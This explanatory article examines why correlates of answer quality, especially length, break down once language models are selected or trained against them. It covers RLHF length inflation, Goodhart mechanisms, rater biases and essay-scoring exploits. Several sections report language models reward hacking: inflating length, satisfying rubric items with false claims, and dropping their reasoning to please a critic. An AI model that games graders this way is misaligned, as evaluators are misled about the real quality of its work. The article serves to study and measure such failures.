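# Why correlates of quality measured on natural responses fail on optimized responses

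## Natural responses, optimized responses and the four ways a proxy can fail

A correlate of quality is a measurable property that tends to accompany good work. The standard example for written answers is length. Among answers written by people or by a lightly tuned language model, longer ones are often more complete, and readers often rate them higher. Judging an answer properly takes expertise and time, so evaluators use properties that are easier to measure, such as length, formatting and polish, as proxies for quality. These proxies may work well until someone selects answers for them or trains a model to produce them. They can then stop tracking quality, even though the original measurement was correct. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

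An evaluator might have experts mark a thousand answers, find that the longer ones are usually better, and start to reward length. The next batch of answers might then be twice as long and no better. Something close to this happened when Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to score highly with an automatic grader. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, its average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments), and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. A second version, which earned less reward for answers that were long relative to its other attempts, averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8, so the improvement did not require the extra length. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, it is unclear whether the answers got better or worse. Training without the length penalty raised its Arena-Hard-Auto score from 66.6 to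 85.8, but on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that corrects for length, its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

The same doubt can affect rankings of competing systems. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a medical model on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, with and without a fixed deduction for every character beyond 2,000. KMed-31B ranks above GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 without the deduction but below both with it, scoring 25.25 against their 41.21 and 31.97. It drops because its answers average about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol. The deduction treats useful text and padding the same, so neither ranking shows whether the extra length was justified.

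### Terms

Length is a *surface feature*, a property of a response that can be measured without judging its content. *Quality* is what the evaluator actually wants, such as correctness and usefulness. A *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for quality. It can be the surface feature itself or a more elaborate score that partly depends on it. *Padding* is text that adds length without adding content. *Natural responses* come from people or a lightly tuned model, without selection or training on the surface feature. *Optimized responses* are either selected for a high score on a proxy that rewards the feature or produced by a model trained to score high on such a proxy.

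A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a given set of responses. At 1 the points lie on a rising straight line, at 0 there is no linear trend, and below 0 one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. The correlation depends on the set, so length and quality may have a correlation of 0.5 in one collection of answers and zero in another.

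Most proxies for text quality start from preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the one a rater preferred. Developers train a reward model on these pairs to score any single response, so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a rater would pick. Raters' habits carry over into the scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists writing style, especially length, as the most common target of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Its explanation is that raters may take length as a sign of thoroughness even when a short answer would be better.

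An evaluator can use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n, one draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n makes the selection stricter. This can favor bad responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a verbose answer, full of mathematical steps, that was wrong and ignored the required format, but that a reward model placed at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored.

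Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself. Developers let the model generate responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward based only on response length reproduced most of RLHF's downstream improvements.

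KL divergence measures how far optimization has moved the distribution of responses from the starting one. For each response from the optimized model, take the logarithm of its probability under the optimized model divided by its probability under the starting model, and average the results. The figure is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the optimized model produces more of what the starting model would rarely have produced. RLHF usually includes it as a brake, so that training maximizes

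average reward − β × KL divergence,

where a smaller β means a weaker brake. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution: the ideal optimized model multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise about sevenfold at β = 0.5 and about 22,000-fold at β = 0.1. A kind of response too rare to turn up in any sample of natural ones can in this way become the usual kind.

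Lamparth and colleagues use the term "measurement-versus-optimization gap" for the difference between the responses on which researchers estimate a reward model's reliance on a feature and the responses that training then produces. The estimate applies to the first distribution and will generally differ on the second. To find out how quality changed on the second, researchers need an *independent quality measure*, such as fresh expert labels or verified answers, that played no part in the optimization.

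### Three outcomes that share the name of failure

Suppose that among natural answers, each extra 100 words goes with an extra half point of quality on a ten-point scale, and that the average answer has 200 words and earns 6 points. The evaluator optimizes until the average answer has 600 words. If the natural relation still held, average quality would be 8.

It may in fact be 8, and the correlation between length and quality among the optimized answers may still be close to zero. All of these answers are long, so the remaining differences in length affect quality much less than other factors do. In that case the answers are fine, but the evaluator needs a measure other than length to rank them against each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the limiting form of this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They prove that when quality and proxy error are both normally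 distributed and their variances meet a certain condition, average quality rises without limit as selection on the proxy gets stricter, while the correlation between proxy and quality among the selected items goes to zero.

Quality may instead have risen to 7. The optimization was then worth doing, but the predicted gain was twice the actual one. Part of the extra length came from something other than better content, either because the proxy was always noisy or because the optimized answers contain padding. The remedy is to discount the forecast and look for a proxy that is closer to quality. In the limit, further optimization does not improve quality at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this a weak Goodhart effect and constructs a case in which quality stops improving beyond a certain threshold, however strict the selection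 becomes.

The third possibility is that quality has dropped to 5, below where it started. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report such a drop in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a reward that counted how many items on a written checklist an answer satisfied. Three leading language models then compared the trained model with the original. When given the checklist, these judges favored the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they favored the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded an answer for containing something, which would explain the result,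 though Mahmoud and colleagues describe that link as correlational, and their judges are models that may share blind spots. An evaluator who finds such a drop should stop, go back to an earlier version and change the proxy.

An evaluator who confuses these outcomes may discard a real improvement because the correlation vanished, or release a worse system after mistaking a drop in quality for ordinary shrinkage. The literature offers little help because it uses labels inconsistently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an effect "strong" when the correlation is negative among the top-scoring items, while Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word when quality falls to its minimum. Quality can fall below its starting level without meeting either definition. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization becomes harmful. If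 they are right, the evaluator has to measure quality during optimization.

### Garrabrant's four mechanisms

The most widely used account of why proxies fail comes from the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later expanded it and defined a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The account has four mechanisms, and several can operate at once.

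In **regressional** failure, the proxy equals quality plus noise. A response with a high proxy score probably has high quality, but it probably also has a large noise term, so its quality is predictably lower than the score suggests. For example, some answers are long because they cover more, and others because their writer is wordy. When length is the proxy, picking the longest of a hundred answers selects for both coverage and wordiness, and usually yields a good answer but not the best one.

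In **extremal** failure, responses with an extreme proxy value may differ in kind from the ordinary ones on which the relationship was observed. Such responses are so rare in natural samples that they can all be bad without noticeably changing the measured correlation. Garrabrant illustrates this with points scattered so that proxy and quality correlate, but restricted to a large circle around the average. The point with the highest proxy value among a modest number does well on both measures, but among an enormous number it lies at the far edge of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum and quality is back at its average.

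Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways extremal failure can happen. A formula may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to answers of 50 to 600 words when the benefit of length levels off at 800. Or the process that generates the responses may change, as when a model trained for length begins to restate its own paragraphs, which few natural writers do. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls the extremal mechanism especially worrying because it may not show up under weak optimization.

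In a **causal** failure, the proxy correlates with quality because quality causes it or a third factor causes both, and someone then raises the proxy without raising quality. Writers who know a subject tend to write longer and more accurate answers, but an instruction to write 500 words adds length without adding knowledge. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a case where length correlated with lower quality. A critic, a network that rates responses, was fitted to data in which long responses were less often correct. A plausible reason is that hard problems make answers both long and wrong, and shortening an answer does not make the problem easier. A model rewarded with the critic's raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 training steps and stopped reasoning. The reward's excess over true accuracy grew from 0.19 to 0.70, while the validation score fell by 17 points by step 100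 and by 32 by step 230.

Garrabrant notes that this mechanism can be recognized because it disappears when one only picks responses that already have a high proxy value. Best-of-n on natural responses is selection of this kind, whereas an instruction to write at length changes how the responses are produced. RLHF is harder to classify. Its ideal solution only reweights responses that the starting model could already have produced, which resembles selection, but the weights can be so uneven that in practice the model produces length in a new way.

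**Adversarial** failure occurs when another agent with a different goal knows which proxy the evaluator uses and makes high proxy values coincide with what that agent wants. A vendor who learns that a buyer's grading system favors long answers can pad its answers and win the contract with a weaker model. Manheim and Garrabrant note that such an agent works through the other three mechanisms, by exploiting noise, extremes or causal structure. Even without an adversary, training a model on scores from a reward model that overrates length is enough to produce padding.

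### Whether regressional error belongs on the list

Some readers of the taxonomy object that its first entry, regressional error, is ordinary statistics and has little to do with what Goodhart meant. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Under purely regressional error, however, the measure is as good as it was before. If quality keeps rising with length among the longest answers, length is still the same imperfect guide to quality. The correlation coefficient does shrink when all the answers are long, but that follows from the narrower range of lengths. On this view, the name "Goodhart's law" should cover only failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant concede part of the point in a footnote, which says that their categories do not match what was originally discussed.

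Garrabrant regards regressional error as by far the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. If it is the only error present, the evaluator should still choose the response with the highest proxy score, but expect its quality to be lower than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* also says this form seems the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule to estimate quality from the score.

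The objection seems right about the word. But it gives evaluators a reason to deal with regressional error first, because without an estimate of the ordinary shortfall, they can't tell whether an observed shortfall is large enough to suggest a breakdown. Whether regressional error is benign also depends on how the noise is distributed. Manheim and Garrabrant assume a bell curve, in which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when large errors are much more common, an extreme score is more likely to reflect a large error than high quality, and selecting harder can become useless or harmful even though the error is independent of quality.

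An evaluator deciding whether to rely on a correlation found on natural responses can begin with the easy checks. The first is to find out why the feature tracked quality, because if the two share a cause, producing the feature directly may not improve quality. The second is to estimate how hard it is to produce the feature without the content. The evaluator can then calculate how selection alone affects the correlation, which gives the shortfall to expect in the ordinary case, and compare the optimized responses with the measured range to see whether that calculation still applies to them. After that, the evaluator has to optimize in steps, measure quality independently at each one, and compare the results with what happened when developers trained language models on length and style. If the feature still distorts the proxy, the last step is to correct for it and test the correction on newly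 optimized responses.

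## Measuring the correlation on natural responses and finding its cause

Before asking why length correlates with quality, an evaluator should check that it does so among responses to the same prompt, because best-of-n and RLHF favor some responses to a prompt over others. A common mistake is to pool responses to different prompts. Some prompts attract answers that are both long and good, which can produce a strong correlation in the pooled data even if the longer answers to any single prompt are no better than the shorter ones.

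### Correlation within a prompt

Suppose an evaluator collects four answers to a question about an obscure tax rule and four answers to a request for a bread recipe. Experts score each answer out of ten.

| Prompt | Two shorter answers | Two longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rule | 100 words each: 4 and 6 points | 200 words each: 4 and 6 points |
| Bread recipe | 500 words each: 7 and 9 points | 600 words each: 7 and 9 points |

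Across all eight answers, length and quality have a correlation of 0.81. Within each prompt the correlation is zero, because the longer answers earn the same marks as the shorter ones. The pooled correlation arises only because the recipe request drew longer and better answers than the tax question. Picking the longest answers to each prompt would therefore not improve quality. To calculate the within-prompt correlation for a whole dataset, one subtracts each prompt's average length and average quality from the length and quality of each of its responses, then correlates the differences.

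Pooling prompt categories can also hide a relationship. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in Gemini models, compared response length with judges' sycophancy scores. The correlation was 0.18 across 1,200 responses, but it was 0.55 in the category "Authority Pressure" and −0.16 in "Egotistical Validation", because the most flattering responses in the latter were short and effusive.

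Scores from a reward model are especially unsuited to pooling across prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, point out that a reward model trained on preference pairs learns only how responses to the same prompt compare. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another would not change its predictions. A pooled correlation between length and reward therefore depends partly on arbitrary constants. It is safer to count how often the longest response to a prompt wins. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports both figures for 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The pooled correlation was 0.31, and the reward model preferred the longest candidate on 30.8% of prompts. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right, though 30.8% is about one and a half times the 20% expected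 by chance.

For preference data, a simple measure is the accuracy of always choosing the longer response. An accuracy of 50% means that length does not predict the labels. In the example above, this rule is right for half of the within-prompt pairs, excluding ties, but for 90% of pairs if the evaluator also compares tax answers with recipes. The same calculation works for features that are either present or absent. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train several leading reward models. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

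Long answers also tend to differ from short ones in other ways, such as how many points they cover. A partial correlation estimates how length relates to quality among answers that are alike in such a respect. For length L, quality Q and coverage C, it is

(r_LQ − r_LC × r_QC) / √((1 − r_LC²)(1 − r_QC²)),

where r_LQ is the ordinary correlation between length and quality, and so on. If length and quality correlate at 0.4, length and coverage at 0.8, and coverage and quality at 0.5, the partial correlation is zero, so among answers with equal coverage the longer ones are no better. With several features, a regression serves the same purpose. Neither method identifies the cause. Having more points to make may lengthen an answer, but a longer format may also give the writer room for more points. In that case, controlling for coverage removes part of the effect that the evaluator wanted to measure.

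A rater's score for one feature can also affect their score for another. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed raters some responses that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as less relevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Overall scores also tracked specific errors more closely when the same people had just looked for those errors, so it is better to have one group of raters score the features and another score overall quality. Hosking and colleagues also plotted quality against length and found that ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem, which a single correlation would not show.

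### Three causes of the same correlation

Suppose that the within-prompt correlation between length and raters' scores is 0.5. This could come about in at least three ways.

Length may correlate with quality because an answer that covers more points needs more words, and readers value the points. If coverage explains all of the variation in quality and a quarter of the variation in length, the correlation between length and quality is 0.5. Some evidence supports this account. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people typically rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) studied model judges and split a response's chance of winning into a part that is independent of length and a part that depends on length through the amount of information. Longer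 responses won mainly because they carried more information, according to the summary of this result in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026).

A common cause, such as effort, may raise both length and quality. Someone who tries harder may write more and also check the facts more carefully, but the extra words don't make the answer correct. If effort explains half of the variation in length and half of the variation in quality, the correlation is again 0.5.

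Raters may simply prefer longer responses. If this preference explains a quarter of the variance in their scores, length and score have a correlation of 0.5 even when length is unrelated to actual quality.

These accounts make different predictions about what happens when someone uses the correlation:

| Source of the correlation | Choosing long natural responses | Lengthening a given response |
|---|---|---|
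| Content makes responses longer | Quality rises | Quality rises if the new words add content, but not if they are padding |
| A common cause raises both | Quality rises | Quality stays the same |
| Raters like length | Scores rise, quality stays the same | Scores rise, quality stays the same |

The two right-hand columns correspond to Garrabrant's test for causal failure, which disappears when one only selects among existing responses. To apply the test, an evaluator can have raters score naturally long and naturally short responses to the same prompts, then lengthen the short ones to match and have those scored too. Suppose the long responses earn 7 points, the short ones 6, and the lengthened ones still 6. Length is then useful for choosing among natural responses, but telling the writer to add length would not help. If the lengthened responses also earn 7, either the added words improved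 them or the raters like length, and the evaluator needs an independent measure of quality to find out which. The test does not rule out regressional and extremal failures, because both can occur even when one only selects.

A common cause is hard to recognize from the results of optimization alone. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against reward models and measured quality with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. They consider a case in which informativeness makes answers both longer and better. The reward model learns to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. They say this would look similar in their curves to regressional error, where quality keeps rising but by less than the proxy predicts. An evaluator who saw such a curve might blame label noise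 and collect more labels. This would not help, because the reward model would still learn that length predicts the label. The example fits training better than selection, since picking the longest natural answers would still tend to pick informative ones.

Natural data often don't show what causes a correlation. *The Granularity Gap* suggests that its correlation may arise because the judges rewarded length or because flattery takes more words. A pure length bias should produce a positive correlation in every category, so the negative correlation in one category is evidence against it. The paper does not decide between the two explanations, and recommends an experiment that holds length fixed.

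### The rewriting test

In a rewriting test, the experimenter changes a response's length or style while keeping its content fixed, then has its quality judged again. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) instead asked two models for concise, default or detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios. The median response grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 800 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max, and scores rose with length in both. As the paper acknowledges, this does not isolate the effect of length. A request for detail also changes the content, so the slope of score against length combines the two effects.

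The experimenter therefore starts from a finished response. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) gives a suitable instruction, telling a language model to add relevant but redundant sentences without adding information or changing the style. The model may still make other changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe a movie review full of typos that a reward model scored at −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to change only whether the review began with a vowel, but it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would attribute the whole two-point rise to the first letter.

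Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite each response twice. To measure the effect of length, the experimenter has a model lengthen a short response and then shorten the result, and compares the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so the other changes it tends to make should cancel out. In the opening-vowel example, the score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o restored the vowel, so the difference between the two rewrites was zero, which is correct. Reber and colleagues also tested the method on a sentiment classifier, which should ignore length. As they made long reviews in the sample more likely to be positive, a plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, the plain comparison also gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite. They suggest that the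 apparent length bias of reward models may be mainly an artifact of plain comparisons.

The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is doubtful for length, since a model may invent details when it lengthens a response and drop useful ones when it shortens one. Reber and colleagues also note that the effect of adding a feature to responses that lack it can differ from the effect of removing it from responses that have it. An evaluator who worries about padding needs to know the effect of lengthening short responses.

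A change in a reward model's score does not show whether a rewrite improved the response, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, had GPT-4o produce a longer and a shorter version of an answer to each, and showed every pair to three paid raters. They removed ties and split votes, and in the remaining 89 pairs people preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time, which suggests they disliked the extra length. Four reward models trained on preference data scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time on average.

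With 89 pairs, the human figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the reported agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six. The two versions in a pair also did not always have the same content. In a published example about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol.

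Jargon and lists show why it helps to compare rewritten pairs with natural ones. Annotators chose the response with jargon in 54.4% of the natural pairs that differed in jargon, but when GPT-4o added jargon to an answer, people preferred that version only 20.9% of the time. Natural jargon may accompany expertise, which adding jargon does not supply. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that raters notice a feature more when it is isolated. Human preference was more strongly related to lists in the rewritten pairs than in the natural ones, so readers may value list formatting for itself.

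When the judge is a model, a second comparison can show whether it recognizes completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with versions expanded mostly by filler and, separately, with truncated versions. A judge that chooses only by length would pick the longer text both times, while one that considers quality would pick it only when the shorter text leaves something out. Three of the five judges favored the padded versions, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, but also chose the complete response over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude slightly disfavored the padded versions, with a score of −0.12, and chose the complete response in 96% of cases.

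An evaluator who has no rewritten responses can compare natural pairs that people rated as equal. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this for spoken answers and found that every model it tested favored the longer of two tied responses. This method inherits any bias in the human ratings. If people overrate length, the longer of two tied answers is probably the worse one.

### Human ratings of style and substance

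Some datasets contain separate ratings for verbosity and correctness. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had at least three annotators score each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Across 21,362 responses, helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.06 with verbosity and 0.08 with length in characters. In the older HelpSteer dataset, the correlations were 0.85, 0.26 and 0.20.

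Wang and colleagues take the change as a sign that verbosity influenced the new annotators less. But the prompts and the models also changed, and the average response was three times as long. The figures are pooled over prompts. The responses are also not entirely natural, because developers had already tuned some of the models on human feedback. The correlation of 0.94 may also mean that annotators hardly distinguished correctness from helpfulness.

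Testing whether style affects judgments of substance requires varying the style and checking the substance independently. Hosking and colleagues did this with hidden instructions that made models answer cautiously or assertively, in simple or complex language. Paid raters marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked a subset of 300, about 60 for each style. The table gives the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which the raters and the researchers each found a factual error.

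| Style of response | Paid raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Paid raters found fewer errors as responses became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The raters missed most errors even in responses written without a style instruction, although they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that assertive answers are better, when part of the relationship comes from errors that raters overlooked. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in complex language, but the paid raters barely noticed the difference. With so few checked responses per style, the differences between neighboring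 rows could be chance. The instruction also changed more than tone, since the cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Besides overlooking errors, raters may give little weight to the ones they find. In a separate analysis of 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

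Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) held correctness fixed more directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They kept the answer the same but varied whether it came with a long explanation, a short one or none, and whether the wording expressed low, medium or high confidence. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People trusted answers with long explanations most and those with no explanation least.

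The long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing yields 0.5. The figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and specialists might have made better use of the explanations.

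Raters can even prefer wrong answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers of about 100 words, some with deliberate factual errors. According to the summary in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), fluent answers with false statements received higher ratings than correct answers that were short or contained grammatical mistakes.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical answers. The preferred responses were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with the criteria that matter most for safety. In such a case, the correlation between length and preference is poor evidence about quality. The evaluator should re-estimate the within-prompt correlation, using labels from experts who have checked the content, before relying on it for selection or training.

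## Estimating what the feature costs to produce without the content

The rewriting test measures how adding a feature to a response changes its quality. Whether people will add the feature depends largely on how much effort it takes. Until recently, a long, well-organized and error-free text took time and skill to write. People who knew the subject could produce one fairly quickly, while others had to look things up or hunt for something to say. Readers could therefore learn something about an author from the length and polish of a text before judging its content. Now anyone can get a page of fluent prose from a language model, so an evaluator needs to know how much of the old correlation depended on the effort of writing.

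### Costs that differ between able and less able writers

Economists call such a feature a signal. The standard account comes from Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that employers can use a degree to recognize able workers even if the courses teach nothing useful, as long as a degree is easier for able people to get.

The same reasoning applies to job applications. Suppose half the applicants for a small programming job are able and half are not, and the employer can't tell them apart. A proposal tailored to the job costs an able applicant $2 worth of time. It costs a less able one $8, because they first have to work out what the job involves. Sending one improves an applicant's chance of getting the job by an amount worth $5. Able applicants gain $3 by writing a tailored proposal and the others would lose $3, so only able applicants write them, and an employer who picks a tailored proposal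 gets an able worker.

Now suppose a writing tool cuts the cost to 10 cents for everyone. Both types gain $4.90 from a tailored proposal, so both send one. The proposals may be better than before, but the chance that one comes from an able applicant falls from 100% to 50%, which is what the employer would have guessed without reading it.

The signal depends on the difference between the two costs. If the tool saved everyone $1.50, the costs would be $0.50 and $6.50, and still only able applicants would write. If it only halved the cost for the less able, to $4, everyone would write and the signal would be gone, although writing would still take effort. Higher stakes can also destroy the signal. If a tailored proposal were worth $10 to an applicant, both types would write one even at the original costs of $2 and $8. The employer could then ask for twice as much detail, at a cost of $4 and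 $16, and only able applicants would find that worthwhile. This remedy fails with the tool because extra detail costs both types the same few cents.

### When people also differ in their ability to game

Applicants in this example differ in only one way. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in two. A person's *natural action* is what they would do if nobody rewarded it, such as the length they would write anyway. Their *gaming ability* is how easily they can go beyond it. The main result is that as the incentive to take high actions grows, observers learn more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

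A simple version appears in the follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). Let η be a person's natural action, γ their gaming ability, β the reward per unit of the observed action, and m a number that is larger when the action is easier to inflate. Adding b units to the natural action costs b²/(2mγ) and earns βb. The last unit is just worth its cost when b = mβγ, so the observed action is

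x = η + mβγ.

Take two writers and set m = 1. The expert naturally writes more, and the padder is better at stretching a text.

| Writer | Gaming ability | Words without a reward | Words at β = 0.5 | Words at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50 | 300 | 325 | 350 |
| Padder | 200 | 200 | 300 | 400 |

At half strength the reward narrows the gap, and at full strength it reverses the order. If both people were equally able to game the reward, they would add the same number of words and the expert would stay ahead. Word count loses its information about expertise because people respond unequally to the reward.

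Across many writers whose natural length and gaming ability are unrelated, the correlation between observed and natural length is

σ_η / √(σ_η² + m²β²σ_γ²),

where σ_η and σ_γ are the standard deviations (the typical spread) of natural length and gaming ability. If both are 100 and m = 1, the correlation is 1 without a reward and 0.71 at β = 1. A tool that makes text three times as easy to inflate raises m to 3, and the correlation drops to 0.32. Cheaper production therefore does the same damage as higher stakes.

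Collecting new data after people have adapted and estimating the relationship again helps, but Frankel and Kartik prove that it still puts too much weight on the feature. Suppose the evaluator wants to know natural length in the example with m = 1. Taking observed length at face value (β = 1) produces a mean squared error as large as ignoring length, even after correcting for the average inflation. Re-estimating after each adaptation until the weight stops changing gives β ≈ 0.68 and cuts the error to 32% of that level. The best weight, about 0.59, cuts it to 29%. It is lower because a smaller reward for length gives people less reason to inflate it.

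Gaming is sometimes useful to the evaluator, although the model assumes it is worthless. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies the ENEM, a Brazilian school exam that began as a measure of school quality. Federal universities in different states started using it for admission at different times between 2009 and 2017, so similar students took the same exam with low or high stakes. Higher stakes widened the score gap between private and public school students by about 10%, which is consistent with wealthier families buying preparation. But the correlation between scores and later college persistence or graduation also rose, by roughly 10–30%. Private school students had improved across a broad range of skills, many of them useful in college.

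Preparing for the ENEM apparently took a work ethic or a capacity to learn, both of which universities want. It would be harder to argue that clicking a button to lengthen an answer takes either. An evaluator should therefore ask both whether people are trying to raise the feature and what raising it requires.

### Nonsense essays and scoring machines

Automated essay scoring faced this problem long before language models. In the 1960s the American psychologist Ellis Page built Project Essay Grade, a program that marked student essays. It could not directly measure the qualities teachers care about, such as fluency and diction. Page called these "trins", for intrinsic variables. The program instead measured approximations he called "proxes", such as the length of the essay and the number of commas, and combined them in a formula fitted to human marks. This can work on ordinary student essays,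 because students who write well also tend to write more and use more varied language. Later systems added other techniques. Perelman's *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* describes E-rater, the test maker ETS's program, as combining proxies with machine learning and language processing.

Les Perelman, a retired MIT professor, tested how much effort it takes to produce the proxies without the content. His BABEL Generator writes a grammatical but meaningless essay in less than two seconds, and Engadget's *Essay generator can spew out BS, still get you an 'A'* (2014) reported that such essays could score 90% or better on automated tests. Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that the essays earned high scores on every platform he tried, including e-rater, which supplies one of the two scores on essays in the Graduate Record Exam. His demonstration shows that an essay with no content could have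 the features the machines rewarded, but not how many students exploited the weakness.

ETS researchers responded with a detector. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) found that a scoring system could flag BABEL essays without harming a large set of essays written in good faith. They acknowledged that BABEL was only one gaming strategy and urged developers to widen the range of writing skills their systems measure. Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the detector solves a nonexistent problem, since he had built the generator for research and students could not use it. He wanted to show that students could insert the proxies into any paper.

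Perelman seems right that detecting one generator's essays leaves the proxies as easy to fake as before. The detector is still useful against anyone who copies his method, but it is designed to detect nonsense, and a language model can now write a coherent essay with little content.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on what happens when a feature becomes easier to produce comes from the job site Freelancer.com. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application consists of a price and a short written proposal. A language model rated each proposal they scored on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had read the job post and understood the task, and Galdin and Silbert combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 18. If a worker had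 copied a proposal almost word for word from an earlier one, they gave it no credit for tailoring. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which they knew for most applicants. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

In that period, the score behaved like one of Spence's signals. When the same worker spent twice as long on an application, the proposal scored about 0.4 points higher on average. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved the worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Among hired workers, each extra point went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Much of this association disappeared once Galdin and Silbert accounted for effort, which suggests that the proposal was informative largely because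 it reflected effort.

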